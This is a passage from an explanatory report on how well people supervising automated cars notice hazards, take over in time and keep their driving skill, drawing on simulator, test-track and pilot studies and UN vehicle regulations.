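Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the laboratory findings hold for driving. Participants sat in a simulated automated vehicle for 40 minutes and monitored the roadway for hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, although carmakers often sell automation as a relief from effort.

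Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported that, in a follow-up by researchers at Texas Tech University and Rice University, the ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concluded that drivers must stay alert until automated systems are completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". These participants had no competing task, so their decline looks like a vigilance decrement and is hard to explain by the kind of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found.

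Manual drivers lose concentration too, so a fair test has to compare manual with assisted driving. Greenlee's team did so in another 40-minute experiment, described in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). Overall hazard perception did not differ significantly between the two, but it deteriorated more during the assisted drive. Drivers using assistance increasingly reported hazards that were not there and had more trouble telling dangerous events from harmless ones. If they had only become more reluctant to report hazards, they would have raised fewer false alarms, so they seem to have lost sensitivity as well. One weakness is that participants only had to press a button when they saw a hazard, which is easier than deciding to overrule a car.

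Lee and colleagues measured how 48 regular drivers responded to hazards in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each driver completed four urban drives, two by hand and two with hands-off driver assistance. Each drive contained six events, such as a pedestrian walking out of an alley and either stopping at the kerb or crossing. The researchers told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. When driving by hand, most people acted before a potential hazard became a real one. With assistance on, they tended to react afterwards, even though they had no reason to wait for the system to act. Perhaps they did not slow down early because their feet were off the pedals and they were not already controlling the car's speed.

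Drivers can also fail to respond to a hazard while looking at it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the system did not avoid. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

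Victor and colleagues, who worked for Volvo Cars, concluded that engagement is partly cognitive. A driver has to see the obstacle and also understand that she needs to act. The people who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have assumed that nobody running a test track would let them hit anything dangerous, and a garbage bag is not always worth swerving for. Both are reasons to expect a lower crash rate on a public road, but probably not zero.

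Pipkorn (2022), *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, includes a later analysis of 76 drivers in this test. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers with high trust in the system crashed, and some hit the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. In a simulator study that Lee and colleagues cite, however, drivers reacted faster to silent failures when their hands were on the wheel. Hands-on rules may therefore save some time for a driver who has already understood the danger, but it is doubtful that they help her understand it.

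### How attention changes over days and weeks

A 40-minute experiment cannot show what happens once a driver is used to the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars with driver assistance for four weeks. Nkusi and colleagues report that, in results published in 2021 and 2025, the odds of distraction and of driving with hands off the wheel while the assistance was on rose from week to week. Because the trials observed real drivers on real roads, they are some of the most direct evidence available on a monitoring duty. But they covered only motorways and similar roads, and the systems dated from 2017 and used older ways of checking on the driver. Four weeks is also short compared with the years people own a car. MIT holds a much larger set of recordings of people driving with assistance,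 but Nkusi and colleagues knew of no published study that had used it mainly to trace how drivers adapt.

Nkusi and colleagues followed 45 drivers through five simulated commutes of 25 minutes each, spread over 9 to 13 days. The car handled traffic lights, pedestrians and junctions by itself, and participants knew they had to monitor it. For 22 of them, it worked faultlessly until the last drive. The other 23 reached five limits of the automation per drive, such as a left turn or heavy rain, at which the car sounded an alert and handed back control after 4 seconds.

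About 19 minutes into the final drive, the system failed silently. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or to a construction barricade 50 metres beyond it in the car's lane, while the display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barricade, about three times as long as the woman in the opening example had to react to the man between the vans.

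| Response to the silent failure | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits in every drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Most drivers avoided the barricade, but a quarter of the whole group came dangerously close to an obstacle that an attentive person could have avoided comfortably. Drivers who had experienced announced limits also reacted sooner and trusted the system less. This fits the 1993 finding that variable reliability keeps people checking. It also suggests that Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about simple practice means that more hours with a system that works do little to improve checking, while experience of its limits may help.

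The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks because researchers tested them in separate studies, one in spring and one in autumn 2024. Also, 35% of the group that met limits drove daily, against 14% of the other, which may explain some of the faster reactions. The sample was mostly young men. Drivers in the first group seemed to look away for shorter periods in the last session than in the previous two, possibly because they expected a surprise at the end, which they would have no reason to expect on an ordinary commute.

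If the result holds, it creates a problem for manufacturers. A car that alerts its driver to take over several times a day keeps the driver attentive but is tiresome to own. As engineers reduce the number of situations that trigger these alerts, drivers get fewer reminders to pay attention, but some failures still happen without warning.

### What cameras and alerts can measure

Driver-monitoring systems can warn anyone who stops watching the road, so one could object that they now solve the problem. These systems matter more each year. About 28% of cars newly registered worldwide in 2024 had Level 2 driver assistance, according to figures that Nkusi and colleagues cite. Older monitoring systems typically sense whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. For new approvals, UN Regulation No. 171 requires a system that tracks the driver's eyes, or head posture if it cannot see the eyes. The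 regulation permits hands-off driving while the driver is looking at the road.

The simulated car in the Munich experiment had such a system. It warned drivers who looked away from the centre of the road for more than 5 seconds at a stretch (the limit in the UN regulation) or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30 (the limit used by Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme). Lights and sounds then escalated from a request to look at the road to a demand that the driver take control, and finally to a notice that the system was shutting down.

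These limits are looser than they may sound. At 50 km/h a car covers 69 metres in 5 seconds, which is more than enough for a pedestrian to appear and for the car to hit him. After a warning for one long glance, the driver could also cancel the sequence by looking at the road for a fifth of a second, which gives her little chance to judge whether the car in front is stationary. After a warning for accumulated glances, she had to look at the road for 2 seconds.

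Drivers in both groups looked away about 20% of the time, and this share stayed level across the five drives. Glances away seemed to grow longer, especially among drivers who had met no limits, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test that change statistically. They suggest that the camera kept the total down, so drivers adapted by taking longer glances instead. The 20% includes looks at the instrument panel, so it is not a simple measure of inattention. Drivers who had met limits looked at the panel more, probably to check whether the automation was still on, and they did better when it failed.

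The near-misses and collisions at the barricade all happened with this monitoring switched on. The experiment had no group without monitoring, so the cameras may have prevented worse outcomes. But they did not make the driver the dependable backup that the objection requires.

Wheel sensors have a similar weakness. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of a car with driver assistance recalled "a few times I forgot to do the nudging" of the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The system beeped and then switched off. This driver had come to think of the nudge as a chore that keeps the system running, which a person can do while thinking about a phone call. Another user kept accidentally switching off the assistance while trying to show that their hands were on the wheel.

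A sensor can record a driver's gaze, head position and pressure on the wheel, but not whether she understands that the car is about to hit something. The drivers in the test-track crashes would have passed a camera's gaze check. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes a related difficulty in research, where even eye movements combined with a memory test gave only an indirect measure of attention.

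A better algorithm may narrow this gap. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues report an algorithm that they say can use eye-tracking data to identify insufficiently engaged drivers while the car is moving. If it works in ordinary traffic, it would do more than check whether drivers are looking ahead. They propose that the car respond by reducing its assistance or turning it off. That seems more promising than another reminder, because a driver who has to steer again gets constant evidence that the car depends on her. It also implies that, for some drivers at some times, the safe course is to stop asking them to supervise.

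### Noticing under each duty

The evidence on whether a driver with a monitoring duty will notice danger is mixed, and noticing becomes less likely as the system improves. Noticing here includes realising that the car will not deal with the danger. Most drivers did so when a large stationary object was straight ahead. On the test track, 55 of 76 avoided it, and in the simulator, 42 of 45 avoided the barricade. By the test set out earlier, a duty to respond to such objects is not nominal, since most ordinary people in the seat can perform it. But these were short drives in which researchers had arranged for something to go wrong. When a pedestrian appears two seconds ahead after months without a failure, the driver has much less to notice and less time to become sure that the car will not respond.

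The length of the watch matters too. Colorado's vetoed bill would have required a person to monitor a truck for as long as it drove itself, which could be many hours on a freight route. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance. A robotaxi company can provide all three by rotating its safety drivers and reviewing recordings of what they missed. Private owners have nobody to relieve them, and they rarely learn about a hazard that both they and the car missed unless they hit it.

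A person with a duty to take over on request is much more likely to notice a problem if the system announces it. In Pipkorn's test-track and road experiments, a hidden human driver simulated the automation. Some supervising drivers crashed into an obstacle after a period of highly reliable assistance, but nobody did when an automated driving function issued a takeover request before the same event. Every participant who experienced automated driving noticed and responded to the requests, though how fast and how well people drive afterwards is a separate question.

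Vigilance research has found that people detect sounds more reliably than sights over long periods, and that they do best when a signal arrives through both senses at once. A loud alert with a flashing display reaches even someone who is looking at a book instead of the road, but it may still fail to reach a person who is asleep or wearing headphones. Nobody has yet observed how large numbers of private owners respond to their first real demand to take over after a year without one.

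The same duty is of almost no help if the system fails silently. The German requirement to respond to obvious circumstances helps only with events that a person who is reading can feel or hear. Slovakia requires the person to take over in a critical situation even without a request. If that rule covers dangers visible only to someone watching the road, a person who is allowed to look away must notice what some drivers missed while looking straight at it.

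## Whether the person can act in time: takeover speed and quality

A person who notices a transition demand still needs time to resume driving. Suppose a woman is reading on a tablet at 70 mph when the alert sounds. She has to notice the alert, look up, work out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is, choose whether to brake or steer, move her hands and feet to the controls, and steady the car. Some of these steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

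Most researchers measure takeover time, which runs from the alert (or from the appearance of the hazard, if there is no alert) to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. Many studies count an input once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel, so the measurement ends before the driver has steadied the car. Someone who wrenches the wheel after 1.5 seconds has a shorter takeover time than someone who checks her mirror and changes lane smoothly after 3 seconds. Researchers therefore have to measure takeover quality separately, by how hard people brake and swerve, whether they check their mirrors and how well they keep their lane.

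### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), compared two warning times in a moving simulator at BMW. The car drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway while the driver, a BMW employee, did a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, an alert sounded as the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash in the lane. Half the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7 seconds away. Another group drove manually and met the same crash with no alert. The analysis covered 28 people in the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

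Drivers given a 5-second warning first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given a 7-second warning after 3.10 seconds. The drivers with the longer warning spent about one of their two extra seconds looking and deciding, which left the other for the manoeuvre.

Drivers taking over from the automation drove badly with either warning. Their combined acceleration from braking and steering averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds' warning, about as much as hard braking on a dry road, and 5.7 m/s² with 7 seconds. The manual drivers, who had been watching the road, needed only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² respectively. Three people with the shorter warning stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The next lane was always empty, but Gold and colleagues concluded that a car in the blind spot could have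 led to a collision.

Two more seconds of warning did not make up for having looked away from the road. The difference in acceleration was statistically significant between automated and manual driving but not between the two warnings, although the groups were small.

### Averages and slow drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

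People tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies, in which people took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds to take over, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A driver with a minute to spare may finish a paragraph, adjust her seat and check her mirrors first, so her long takeover time is weak evidence that she could not have acted sooner.

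Some experiments changed one condition and kept everything else the same. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, or 42 metres of travel at 70 mph, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Closing their eyes beforehand slowed people by 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly as a precaution.

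Zhang and colleagues advise against handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. For cars that may give only a few seconds' warning, their advice supports the Czech ban on handheld calls over Japan's more permissive rule. Holding a phone matters much less if the car gives a minute's notice.

Most takeover experiments put people under time pressure, but many real handovers will be routine, such as those before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) therefore studied non-urgent handovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 mph. Those busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median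 driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. They also repeat a warning that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

Even rare slow takeovers matter because people will take over so often. A commuter who takes over twice a day on 225 working days does so 450 times a year. If she is dangerously late once in 1,000 takeovers on average, she has about a 36% chance of at least one late takeover that year. An experiment with a few dozen people cannot detect a rate that low. Even if all 49 participants in a study took over in time, the true failure rate could be almost 6% (at the 95% confidence level). Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. They declined to recommend a safe warning time because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen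 asleep.

### The first ten seconds at the wheel

*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019), published by the British motoring research charity the RAC Foundation, reports a simulator study of 49 drivers at the University of Nottingham. Each driver made a 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, during which the car drove itself along a dual carriageway at about 70 mph. Participants brought their own things to do. More than 80% used a smartphone, while others read or worked on laptops, and at least one slept. Sixty seconds before the handover, the car told them to prepare to drive, and at 10 seconds it told them to take control.

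On Monday, participants took an average of 7 seconds to look at the road after the first announcement and 16 seconds to put both hands on the wheel. By Friday, they took 4 seconds to look at the road but 20 seconds to put both hands on the wheel, probably because they had learned how long they could wait. Four of them took more than a minute that day, by which time the car had stopped driving itself. More participants had their eyes on the road at the moment of handover on Friday (39 of 49) than on Monday (22).

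Drivers struggled to steer steadily after they took control of the car. On Monday cars drifted an average of more than 2 metres from the centre of their lane within three seconds, far enough to cross into the next lane, and were still about 1.5 metres off centre after ten seconds. On Tuesday and Wednesday drivers took about 8 seconds to get back inside their lane. On Monday 57% of drivers had to look down to find the pedals, and on Friday 44% did.

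Some of the drift may have been deliberate, because the automated car used the right-hand lane and British drivers normally return to the left. Burnett and colleagues doubted this explanation because drivers steered back towards their original lane. The simulator's steering wheel may also have exaggerated the drift, because drivers could not feel the car move.

On Thursday the car ran into thick fog and gave drivers only 10 seconds' notice to take over. They kept their lane better than on any of the previous three days. Burnett and colleagues suspect that the urgent alarm made the drivers concentrate, but they had also had three days of practice. Their steering and speed still varied more than when they drove manually earlier in the same journey. They had no obstacle to avoid, so the experiment tested whether they could resume driving in fog at short notice, which is easier than avoiding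 a crash.

The wording of the instructions also affected mirror checks on Thursday. Half the drivers had a display with instructions to check for hazards before taking control, and 36% of this group checked their left and right mirrors. Among drivers whose display only had an instruction to take control, nobody checked the right mirror and about 4% checked the left.

### How much time the UN rules give

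UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum warning time for cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which entered into force in January 2021. It initially covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on responding to emergency vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

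While the system is driving, it must check that the person is in the driver's seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. It must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or the use of a control reserved for the driver. If these signs are missing, the car warns her, and if she does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. These checks can establish that she is awake, but she may still be unaware of the traffic, for example because she has a laptop on her knees.

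The car keeps driving after it demands a takeover, and must make the alert more insistent within 4 seconds. It must also suspend whatever the person was doing on its built-in screens, according to a copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. The person may still be holding their own phone or book, and handheld devices slow people down most.

If she does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. When the need to hand over is predictable, for example because the motorway is ending, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for her.

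In June 2026 the UN body responsible for vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which also covers vehicles with no driver. It is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026). Governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of the year. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case, which is evidence that their system does not create unreasonable risk. Japan's representative told the UN body that the drafts relied less on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

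This approach makes the evidence on slow drivers more important, because a manufacturer whose safety case depends on a human takeover should have to justify the warning time for the people who will buy the car, including those who are slow to take over. How strictly authorities will judge this is uncertain, because the guidance on interpreting the regulation was still a draft due for discussion in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that Britain proposed during the drafting that a system with a "fallback user" could respond to police instructions by transferring control to that person. The person in the driver's seat could then help with the blue-light problem described earlier, but only after the system had detected the police.

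### Ten seconds and two seconds at 70 mph

At 70 mph a car covers about 31.3 metres a second, so it travels 313 metres during a 10-second transition demand. A hazard that the driver notices 2 seconds ahead is 63 metres away. The table converts the measured times into distances.

| Measured time | Seconds | Distance covered at 70 mph | Distance left in a 10-second demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest unhurried takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 1.9 | 59 m | 254 m |
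| Average first braking with a 5-second warning (Gold and colleagues) | 2.06 | 64 m | 249 m |
| Average takeover across studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 | 85 m | 228 m |
| Average first look at the road on Monday (Burnett and colleagues) | 7 | 219 m | 94 m |
| Average time to put both hands on the wheel on Monday (Burnett and colleagues) | 16 | 501 m | None |
| Slowest unhurried takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 | 804 m | None |

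Stopping from 70 mph takes about 70 metres, assuming the same hard braking as in the earlier city example (7 m/s²). In a 10-second demand, a driver with the average takeover time would take control with three times that distance left. The two slowest times in the table are longer than 10 seconds, but they come from people who had no reason to hurry. If a driver took 25.7 seconds, the car would start braking after 10 seconds. At 4 m/s², the normal maximum deceleration for this manoeuvre under Regulation 157, it would stop about 8 seconds and 122 metres later. The car would therefore already be stationary when the driver took control, 435 metres from where the alert began.

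Someone who takes over after 9 seconds could be in more danger, because her intervention cancels the automatic stop. By then the car has travelled 282 metres. If the demand begins 313 metres before a closed lane, she has 31 metres left and cannot stop in time. Under the rule for planned handovers, the demand must begin at least 435 metres before the closure at this speed, unless the car has already slowed. That would leave her about 150 metres, which is enough to stop but leaves little margin if she is still finding the pedals.

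Even a driver who brakes instantly cannot stop in time for a stationary obstacle 63 metres ahead. She can only steer round it or hit it more slowly. The average takeover across studies would come after the impact. Someone supervising driver assistance would be a little quicker, taking over in about 1.8 seconds on average, according to the combined effects in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model. This estimate is for an urgent situation in which she is not doing another visual task and hears no alert. She would then be about 6 metres from the obstacle. A person driving by hand would probably crash too if she first saw the obstacle from 63 metres away, but she would often have seen it earlier and already be slowing down.

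### Volunteers who expect a test

Participants' expectation of a test and their safety in a simulator probably bias takeover times in opposite directions.

People take over faster when they expect to have to. Zhang and colleagues found that participants took over about a second sooner the second time than the first, and about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. The averages also exclude people who did not react before reaching the obstacle.

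People can be slower to take over in a simulator because nobody gets hurt if they finish typing a message first. This may explain some of the long delays in Nottingham. Only five of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars, but more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different average takeover times.

Expectation is probably the larger bias in urgent takeovers, because an alarm and an approaching obstacle give people a reason to hurry even in a simulator. If so, real owners would be slower than the published averages, particularly at their first takeover in months. Adding one second to the average takeover time gives about 3.7 seconds, which fits easily into a 10-second demand but uses more than half of a 7-second warning. In unhurried handovers, people may respond more slowly in experiments than they would on a real motorway. The experiments provide little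 evidence about people who are ill, drunk or deeply asleep.

### Planned handovers and sudden emergencies

Most people can act in time when the handover is planned. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, and the car stops automatically if the driver takes too long, although stopping on a motorway carries risks. Drivers need more time to drive well than to take hold of the wheel, and many drivers in Nottingham were still unsteady ten seconds after a handover, even with a minute's notice. A planned handover should therefore end on a straight, quiet stretch of road, well before a junction. This is possible because the end of the car's permitted route is known in advance.

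A takeover within the time limit is not always safe. With 5 to 7 seconds' warning, most people will act, but they may brake too hard, or change lane without looking and hit another car while avoiding the obstacle.

If an emergency is sudden and the car does not announce it, only a monitoring duty can help, and not by much. In the opening example, the driver had a little under two seconds to start braking for the pedestrian. Someone supervising the car without an alert takes almost exactly that long on average (1.8 seconds). Many drivers would therefore brake too late, even if they were as alert as volunteers in an experiment.

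## Whether the person can still drive well: skill fade in pilots and drivers

The third condition is that a driver who reaches the controls in time can still use them well. The woman in the opening example has used her pedals only to park for eight months. If her car hands back control on a motorway in heavy rain, she has to make judgements that she made every week a year ago: how hard she can brake on a wet road, how sharply she can steer, and whether the van behind her has room to stop.

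Skill fade is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. Several other problems can look the same to someone who sees only the crash. A driver may skid because she never learned to brake hard in the wet. A man of 75 may react more slowly than he did at 50 even if he drives every day. Someone who looks up from a phone too late may have had all the skill she needed. Practice can restore a faded skill, but it does little about ageing or distraction, and someone who never learned the skill needs to be taught it first.

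Unsteadiness just after a takeover is also a separate problem from skill fade. The drivers who drifted out of their lane in the Nottingham simulator were readjusting to the wheel after only half an hour away from it, which is too short a time to forget how to steer. Someone who has barely driven for a year would face the same readjustment with less skill.

To measure skill fade directly, researchers have to test people, stop them practising, and test them again on the same task, ideally alongside a group that kept practising. Airlines are unlikely to keep pilots away from the controls for a year for an experiment, so most studies of working pilots compare those who often fly by hand with those who rarely do. The two groups may differ in other ways.

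These studies distinguish two kinds of skill, and an emergency usually requires both. Hand-eye control means moving the controls in response to what one sees and feels, as when a driver steers round a traffic cone. Cognitive skill means keeping track of the situation, working out what has gone wrong and planning what to do next, as when a driver remembers that a motorcycle was coming up on her right and decides to brake instead of changing lane.

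### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. She was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, but researchers who study pilots and drivers still cite her argument. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. People keep the skills for taking over only by using them, and automation removes most occasions for using them. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so operators whose skills have faded need more skill than usual.

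According to Bainbridge, the first thing operators lose without practice is their feel for how large a correction to make and when to make it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting and correcting too far. A formerly experienced operator who has not practised "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator also has trouble telling whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. A driver who steers against the pull of a burst tyre could have the same difficulty if the car then swings the other way.

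Her second point was that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. She asked readers to think of a school subject they had not considered since the exam. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In some plants they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver responding to a transition demand may have ten seconds.

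Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. Legislators have mostly assumed the opposite, since the person at the wheel of a Level 3 car needs only an ordinary licence in every country compared earlier. She also argued that training is not enough for failures that develop within seconds and without warning, which need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

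She bases the paper's argument on reasoning and earlier studies, and reports no new experiment. Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it gives no way to predict how much skill a person loses in a year, or whether skill at steering a car fades as quickly as skill at controlling a chemical process.

### Hands remember longer than procedures

General research on skill decay supports part of the argument. A 1998 meta-analysis by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues covered studies in which people learned a task and then stopped practising it. People lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and they retained physical tasks better than mental ones. The tasks varied widely, so the analysis is a better guide to which skills are vulnerable than to how quickly a driver would lose them.

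A classic aviation experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found the same division. They trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, stopped them flying altogether, and tested them again after four months. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' ability to read instruments and move the controls was surprisingly resistant to forgetting, provided they had learned it well, but that their recall of procedures, mental arithmetic, sense of where the aircraft was and recognition of abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. American rules reflect this difference by letting private pilots go much longer without practice if they fly by sight than if they fly on instruments.

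Mengelkoch and colleagues tested the same people before and after a break, so their experiment is good evidence that skills fade. But those people had no practice during the break, while airline pilots and most owners of automated cars still get some. They may also keep practicing one part of the task while no longer practicing another.

### Recent practice and precise flying

The pilots of an Airbus A321 chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand. The weather was good and the aircraft had no faults. They forgot to select a setting on the flight computer, so it did not prompt them to descend, and they ended up slightly too high. They had enough distance left to correct this, but the pilot flying could not settle the aircraft. It wandered up and down, lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly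 Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) reports that the investigators judged the pilot's manual skill inadequate and a significant factor in the accident. A single accident seldom shows whether a pilot's skill has faded or was always poor.

Ebbatson, a doctoral student at Cranfield University, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a full-motion simulator. They averaged 5,887 hours of commercial flying, and all had just passed their regular licence check. They flew with one engine shut down and without an autopilot, an automatic throttle or the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. They made an instrument approach in a crosswind, then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway.

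An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as having desirable manual skills. The other 22% were rated tolerable, a standard that did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but that the airline would not want others to copy. Total flying hours did not predict any measured aspect of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily during the approach. This recent practice explained about 19% of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed, after allowing for total flying hours. Speed matters because an aircraft that flies too slowly can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift.

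These results, which Ebbatson and three colleagues published in *Ergonomics* in 2010, have two weaknesses. First, Ebbatson recorded more than 70 measures of how each pilot flew, and recent practice was significantly related to only 12 of them, when about four would be expected by chance. Recent practice also did not predict how closely pilots followed the guidance beams to the runway. Second, pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. Some told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22" because switching off the automation risked straying from their course, but leaving it on would erode their skill. Confident pilots may fly by hand more because they are already good at it.

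Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided much of this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules determined how much practice they got. A short-haul pilot may land several times in a day, while a long-haul pilot spends most of a flight at cruising altitude and shares the landings with colleagues. An airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 of its pilots, who flew a 10-minute approach to Munich without an autopilot in gusty wind and low cloud. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the details of the four groups:

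| Group | Number | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Comparing the four groups also helps to separate the effects of practice and ageing. The short-haul captains were on average seven years older than the long-haul first officers, so they should have flown worse if age were the main cause.

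The main doubt is that some of the difference between the groups could have come from the aircraft. Short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots a simulated A340, which is over four times heavier. The manufacturer designed them to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assumed that pilots can control both with similar precision, but no group flew both.

Pilots may also differ in how precise they try to be. Haslbeck and colleagues distinguished pilots who kept making small corrections from those who accepted a steady error. When controlling height, short-haul pilots relied mainly on frequent corrections in 78% of cases, and long-haul pilots in 57%. A pilot who leaves a small error alone may be able to correct it but see no need. But all the pilots were told to fly as accurately as they could, so a difference in effort probably isn't the whole explanation.

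*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in the same research group, shows the practical size of the loss more clearly. Seven of 27 long-haul captains (26%) went outside the limits a pilot must stay within to keep a licence, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers (7%). The captains' recent simulator training had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying, so the contrast was larger than ordinary flying alone would have made it. The two papers probably share many pilots, so they aren't independent confirmations.

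Pilots and drivers may not know how much skill they have lost. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but performed every manoeuvre below the standard for the American airline licence. By contrast, 77% of the pilots in Ebbatson's study thought that automation had eroded their skills. Neither result shows that pilots can judge their own decline accurately. Drivers have even less evidence to judge by, because nobody measures how smoothly they brake.

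### What airline pilots kept and lost

The pilots in Munich could still fly, though less precisely. Casner and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. Their 16 volunteers averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still sometimes practised with the autopilot and related displays switched off. None practised navigating with the radio beacons that the computer had replaced.

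The experimenters removed the automation step by step. Without telling the pilots, they also disabled the system that announces faulty instruments. They then made an altimeter, a heading indicator and finally every airspeed display give false readings. A second pilot sat alongside but offered no advice.

| Task | How often it went wrong |
|---|---|
| Holding the course by hand while arriving | 1 of 48 attempts |
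| Holding the speed by hand while arriving | 7 of 48 attempts (4 of 48 with the autopilot on) |
| Setting the final course without the navigation computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
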